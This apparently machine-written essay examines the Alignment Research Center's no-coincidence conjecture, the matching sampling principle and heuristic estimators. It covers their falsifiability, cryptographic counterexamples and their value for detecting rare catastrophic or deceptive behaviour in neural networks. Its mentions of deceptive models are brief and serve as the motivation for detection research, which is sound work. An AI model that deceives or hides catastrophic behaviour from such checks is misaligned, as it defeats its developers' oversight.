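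Interactive proofs would help only with the final check. Someone would still have to complete the search, but they could then convince a person with a much weaker computer of the result by answering a series of random questions.

A critic also cannot avoid the search by giving a short proof that C has property P, because a verifier with a built-in proof checker would accept that proof as an explanation.

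Supporters of V could invite critics to submit circuits that have property P for a hidden reason, and the supporters would then try to explain them. Anyone could check an explanation by running V. Failing to find one would not refute the claim, because an explanation might still exist.

### Testing the matching sampling principle

Testing a particular estimator is much easier. Wu and colleagues and the 2026 contest did this by running estimators on chosen networks and comparing their error with that of sampling, given the same amount of computation. If an estimator has a larger error, the claim that it matches sampling on those networks is false.

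To check the estimator, a tester needs to know the true average, usually from a much larger sample. Measuring a catastrophe probability of 10⁻¹⁸ this way would take more than 10¹⁸ runs, so the estimator is hardest to check where it would be most useful. Testers could instead build networks with a known failure rate, but these might be easier to analyse than networks trained in the ordinary way.

Nobody can refute the general principle until "mechanistic" is defined. ARC can also explain away individual failures by claiming that adding another argument to the explanation would fix the estimate. The principle limits the explanation's length and the estimator's running time, so ARC can't add arguments forever, but a critic would still have to show that no suitable explanation exists within those limits.

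Defining "mechanistic" would not be enough to make the train-and-explain version falsifiable, because it claims that every training algorithm T has an explaining algorithm E. Naor warns about claims of this form, citing the *knowledge of exponent* assumption as an example.

Suppose g and h are public numbers, where h = gˣ mod P for a prime P and a secret x. The task is to produce gᶻ and hᶻ, both modulo P, for some exponent z. The only apparent way to do this is to choose z and compute both powers. The assumption is that, for every efficient program that produces such pairs, another program produces the same pairs *together with z*.

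Naor says this assumption fits none of his three grades. If a critic wrote a program that seemed to produce pairs without using z, it would be hard to show that no second program could recover z. ARC's explaining algorithm E plays the role of this second program. If a critic presented a training algorithm whose networks nobody could explain, ARC could reply that a suitable E exists but nobody has found it yet.

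Cryptographers have still used such assumptions, so ARC's claim has a precedent. Hada and Tanaka relied on the knowledge-of-exponent assumption to build a three-message *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Naor lists building one from an efficiently falsifiable assumption as an open problem.

ARC could make the train-and-explain version easier to refute by specifying one method for turning any training algorithm T into its explaining algorithm E. A critic could then refute it by finding one T for which that method led to bad estimates. The conjecture would still need a definition of "mechanistic", or a specific estimator in place of the general claim.

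The research programme on heuristic estimators still addresses an open problem, not a conjecture. Someone might prove that no efficient estimator has all the exact properties on ARC's list, but ARC could then weaken one of them.

### What outside researchers think

Naor notes that his grades ignore the history of attempts to break an assumption, though he considers that history a major reason for adopting one. Factoring has withstood decades of attempts, whereas ARC published the no-coincidence conjecture only in 2025, and few outsiders have written about it.

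Aaronson is sceptical. He asks whether a short certificate can show that a network with 2n input bits and n outputs produces at least one positive output on every input, and so distinguish it from a network with random weights. Because there are 2²ⁿ possible inputs, a random network should almost never have this property by chance. This version therefore avoids the flaw in the conjecture he published with Dunbar, which has only n input bits.

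Aaronson suspects that a network with this property might have it by default for a "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". But he likes that the question has an answer, and thinks the answer would tell us something new about interpretability. His doubt and most of ARC's confidence rest on intuition, so neither is strong evidence.

Aaronson also describes a more recent question from ARC's Eric Neyman about whether a short summary of training could replace the full record. Let x be the training data and random choices, n² bits in total, and let f(x) be the trained model, with n bits. Some properties of the model depend only on f(x) but may be easy to compute only if x is also known. Neyman asks whether there is always a summary of roughly n bits that is easy to compute from x and makes these properties easy to compute.

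Aaronson proposed a possible counterexample based on the RSA cipher. Let N be the product of two unknown primes p and q, and let f(x) = bˣ mod N for a suitable number b. The properties to compute are the values of cˣ mod N for other numbers c. The remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short summary, but there is no obvious way to compute it without factoring N.

For example, if N = 77, b = 2 and x = 127, the model is 2¹²⁷ mod 77 = 51. The primes are 7 and 11, so we divide 127 by 6 × 10 = 60 and get a remainder of 7. This is enough to compute 3¹²⁷ mod 77, which equals 3⁷ mod 77 = 31. Someone who couldn't factor 77 would not know to divide by 60.

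A reader of Aaronson's blog suggested another counterexample, based on a form of encryption that should resist quantum computers. Aaronson liked it but noted that somebody would have to create and withhold a secret key, which is hard to relate to ordinary training.

These examples do not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires G only to match what we could learn by running the trained network. A network that contains only bˣ mod N has no known efficient way to compute cˣ mod N either. But the examples show that a precise, external question is useful, because people outside ARC could attack it using ordinary cryptography.

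### Comparison with factoring

| Claim | External? | Precise? | Can people check a refutation? | Outside scrutiny | Link to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | Yes | Yes | Yes, by multiplying the factors | Decades of attempts to break it | None, but a proof links it to the security of Rabin's cipher |
| No-coincidence conjecture | Yes | Yes, but with unspecified polynomial limits | Only through a proof that covers every verifier | A paper by Dunbar and Aaronson, De Bona's post and online comments | No reduction, because V may accept circuits that lack property P |
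| A particular verifier works | Yes | Yes, once ARC specifies its limits | Yes if it accepts too many random circuits; generally no if it misses a circuit with P | None, because ARC has not proposed one | Same as above |
| Matching sampling principle | Mostly | No, because "mechanistic" is undefined | No, but people can test particular estimators | A public contest on random networks | Could help estimate rare catastrophes, given a reliable detector |
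| Train-and-explain version | Mostly | No, for the same reason | No, because an unknown explaining algorithm might work | Little beyond related questions such as Neyman's | Closest, because it covers the training process, but its guarantee is too weak |
| Heuristic estimators | Yes | No, because it is a research goal | There is no claim to refute yet | Little outside ARC | Indirect, through possible uses of an estimator |

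## What would a proof or a refutation establish for alignment?

Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Either would be a major result in complexity theory, but its value for alignment would depend on the argument used, because the conjecture could be true or false for reasons that have little to do with explaining neural networks.

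### A proof that supplies no verifier

The conjecture is only that some efficient verifier V exists. If someone proved this by contradiction, we would know that V exists, but not which program it is.

For some problems, a standard trick turns such a proof into a program that runs every candidate in turn and keeps the first answer that passes a check. The trick fails here because nobody can quickly check whether a candidate was right to accept a circuit. A variation might still work, in which the explanation π contains a candidate verifier W, a formal proof that W accepts very few random circuits, and an explanation for W to read. V checks the proof, runs W, and accepts if W does.

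V has to be stricter with longer candidates, because there are more of them. Suppose it requires a candidate L bits long to have a proven acceptance rate of at most 2^(−L−7), and no candidate's code is the beginning of another's. All the candidates together then accept at most one random circuit in 128, which meets the 99% condition.

For large n, this V works if there is a verifier that works, runs within V's time limit, and has a provable acceptance rate that shrinks towards zero as n grows. ARC would then have a program to run, but it still wouldn't know which W to put in an explanation or how to find the rest of it.

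### Why the standard axioms probably cannot settle it

ZFC is the list of axioms from which mathematicians derive nearly all of mathematics. A statement is independent of ZFC if the axioms neither prove nor disprove it. The Alignment Research Center thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, because a proof would have to rule out luck.

At large n, we should not expect any circuit to have property P by chance. A finite number of such circuits would not make the conjecture false, since V could include a list of exceptions, but infinitely many of them, at larger and larger n, might. The estimated odds of this are extremely low, but they are calculated as if the circuits' behaviour were random. The circuits are fixed mathematical objects, and ARC doubts that anyone could prove from the axioms that none of them has P by chance. The mathematician John Conway called statements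 like this "probvious", meaning that they have a convincing heuristic argument but perhaps no proof.

Independence also requires that the axioms cannot disprove the conjecture, which follows if the conjecture is true and the axioms are reliable. If the conjecture is false, this reasoning does not rule out a disproof. ARC's suspicion assumes that NP ≠ coNP, since a proof that the two classes are equal would also prove the conjecture.

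### A specific verifier with good evidence

ARC thinks it is realistic to find a particular V that probably works, even if nobody can ever prove that it does. Confidence that V misses no circuit with property P would have to come from failed attempts to find one that it misses, much as confidence that factoring is hard comes from failed attempts to factor large numbers efficiently.

This would be more useful to ARC than a bare existence proof, because V would have to include a way of writing down every kind of structure that can produce property P. One ARC researcher writes that ARC does not yet have a "periodic table" of types of structure, a good way of encoding them, or a complete understanding of what to do with structure once someone has pointed it out. If an encoding worked for circuits, researchers could try it on small trained networks. That would be a new research project, since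 working for circuits would not guarantee that the encoding covered the structures that training produces.

### True for an uninteresting reason

A verifier might also satisfy the conjecture even if its explanations don't describe any mechanism. If the compression verifier satisfied it, for example, we would learn that every large circuit with property P is compressible, but not why any of them has no hits. ARC would then probably revise the conjecture, as it did when the version for triangles in graphs proved too easy.

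One stronger requirement is that an explanation separate a circuit's structure from its arbitrary details. The Alignment Research Center's best guess about how to communicate structure draws on *sophistication*. The sophistication of a string is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. A random string has almost no sophistication, because "it's random" describes everything important about it, even though no short program can print it.

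For circuits, π might specify the set of all circuits that leave their first n bits unchanged, and V would check that C looks like a typical member. About 37% of that set has property P, so V should accept. If π specified a set in which P was as rare as expected by chance, V should reject, even if the description greatly compressed the circuit. This is only a sketch, because estimating how common P is within an arbitrary set is itself a problem for heuristic arguments.

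ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason. This is plausible because the conjecture, as worded, lets V use π in any way, and a refutation has to show that every possible V fails.

### Two kinds of refutation

Some refutations would only expose a mistake in how the conjecture is stated. For example, Hilton says ARC would probably abandon the conjecture if property P turned out to be common, but that would show only that P was the wrong coincidence to study. The version for neural networks already has a flaw of this kind, which a small change would fix.

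A more serious refutation would show that circuits can have an extremely unlikely property without any short explanation. One test is whether the argument still works after reasonable changes to the conjecture, such as a different mix of gates, deeper circuits or another equally rare property. If it did, the flaw would be in the idea that surprising behaviour always has a reason an algorithm can use.

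ARC says that a refutation of the conjecture might cause it to lose faith in the explainability of neural networks, as it uses the term, and to change direction. It describes its belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for its whole agenda. ARC bases its belief that networks have explanations on a more general belief that *all* surprising mathematical structure has an explanation. If it gave up the general belief, it would need a separate reason to think that networks have explanations.

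The matching sampling principle could still hold formally, because the estimator G does not have to verify π. If a circuit had property P for no reason, π could contain the statement that the circuit has no hits, and G would correctly estimate their frequency as 0. The Alignment Research Center says that if an all-knowing oracle had picked the most misleading parameters, π could include that fact. But someone would have to know the fact to include it, and the intuition behind the principle, that a large gap between an estimate and the truth must have a structural cause, would be much weaker.

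### Would there be inscrutable circuits inside AI models?

If the conjecture is true and somebody finds an accurate verifier, Dunbar and Aaronson would see this as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If the conjecture is false, they would see this as evidence that "inscrutable circuits can be common", and would expect to find them inside AI models.

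The first inference is limited because V detects structure only when given a suitable π, and the conjecture does not imply that anyone can find one.

The second inference has a larger gap. A refutation only has to show that every verifier misses at least one circuit with P. The missed circuits could be rare even among circuits with P, and they must be rare among random circuits because P itself is rare.

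If the conjecture is false, any verifier that accepts every circuit with property P also accepts more than 1% of random circuits. On a more charitable reading, this means that some circuits with the property could not be told apart from a sizeable share of random ones, even with an explanation. But almost all of those random circuits have hits, as we would expect, so there is no coincidence in them to explain.

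Drawing conclusions about trained models from results about circuits is harder still. Dunbar and Aaronson introduce the conjecture as a measure of what white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, can do in the average case. But only the 99% condition is about average circuits, so a refutation could rest entirely on very unusual ones. Their theorem covers only random weights, so it doesn't establish what effect training has.

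Training is also an efficient process, so a verifier with enough time to rerun it could accept a record of it as an explanation, no matter how strangely the network works inside. For AlphaZero, which learned without a dataset, that record would need only a short program and a random seed.

This argument is weaker for a language model, because the training record would include a huge dataset. Someone who could choose the data freely might steer training towards almost any network, and a verifier that accepted every training record would then accept too many networks. Even so, a refutation of the conjecture would not identify any inscrutable mechanism in a trained model. The more pressing danger for developers is that a useful explanation exists but nobody can find it.

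### Settling the question for one trained architecture

The main version of the matching sampling principle has a similar limitation, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this version "not very useful" on its face. ARC points out that solving the train-and-explain version for even one architecture would guarantee accuracy on average over training runs.

ARC has tried to do this for a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random and stay fixed, while gradient descent trains the weights from the hidden layer to the output. There are two problems to solve:

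1. Given an explanation π, estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling would. This has to work for every possible setting of the output weights, on average over the random first layer.
2. Read the full record of training and produce π, in time proportional to the length of the record.

ARC does not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work, because the largest cumulants might be high-order ones that the method drops. It instead approximates the total arriving at the output neuron by a polynomial in the inputs, and π lists the polynomial's coefficients. For example, suppose there is one standard normal input z and the total is

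f = az + b(z² − 1)

The mean of f is 0, its variance is a² + 2b², and its third cumulant is 6a²b + 8b³. The coefficients a and b therefore determine the distribution of f, which G can use to estimate the average after the final activation function. With many inputs and a high-degree polynomial, each cumulant becomes an infinite sum of products of coefficients.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients alongside gradient descent. The explanation can hold them as long as the sampling budget it has to match is smaller than the number of hidden neurons. The remaining difficulty is adding up the infinite sums. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but otherwise ARC needs a way to recognise which terms it can ignore. ARC reported substantial partial progress in 2025, but by June 2026 it still had no non-trivial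 example that it fully understood.

A solution would be a modest result about a narrow class of networks, and ARC says the algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice. Training in this setting only adjusts how much weight the network gives to a fixed collection of random features, which leaves little room for anything like a plan to deceive. But a solution would carry out ARC's central steps in order for the first time, by watching training, writing an explanation, and making an accurate estimate. A proof or refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture might not give other researchers an algorithm to run. With a solution to this problem, they could run the algorithm, compare it with sampling, and try to extend it to networks in which every layer is trained.

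A success with random recurrent networks might generalise further. These networks apply the same weights at every step and can in principle carry out any computation, so even random weights can produce interesting structure. The Alignment Research Center thinks matching sampling on them could be major progress towards the full principle.

Failure would be harder to interpret while "mechanistic" is undefined, but repeated failure on a small, purely computational problem would still count against ARC. The researcher who returned in 2026 says ARC could no longer excuse such a failure by calling the network's behaviour an unexplainable fact about the world. He welcomes this because the bolder claims should help ARC succeed or fail faster.

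### If the framework works but the plan does not

Hilton hopes for a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people can convincingly apply to neural networks. He expects it to be useful for something, for the same reason that a complete account of a network's mechanisms would be, so he thinks the best case for ARC's research does not depend on its present plan for using explanations. On this view, estimating rare catastrophes and detecting anomalies are worth working out as proofs of concept, and ARC could replace them with better applications later. He adds that some people at ARC may disagree.

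Matolcsi agreed that such a framework would be exciting, but asked for a valuable application that did not require ARC to deal with patterns learned from real data. After discussing the question with others, Hilton could offer only one, estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe over a formally defined set of inputs, and he did not find it very compelling. The model would still have learned from real data, and explaining even a purely formal event might require the patterns it learned. The restriction to formal definitions would also limit what a developer could learn.

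Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that ARC's work will at least yield a practical technique along the way, just as interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal values into simpler features. Such a technique could help developers even if the no-coincidence conjecture were false, but it wouldn't provide the guarantee that ARC set out to find.
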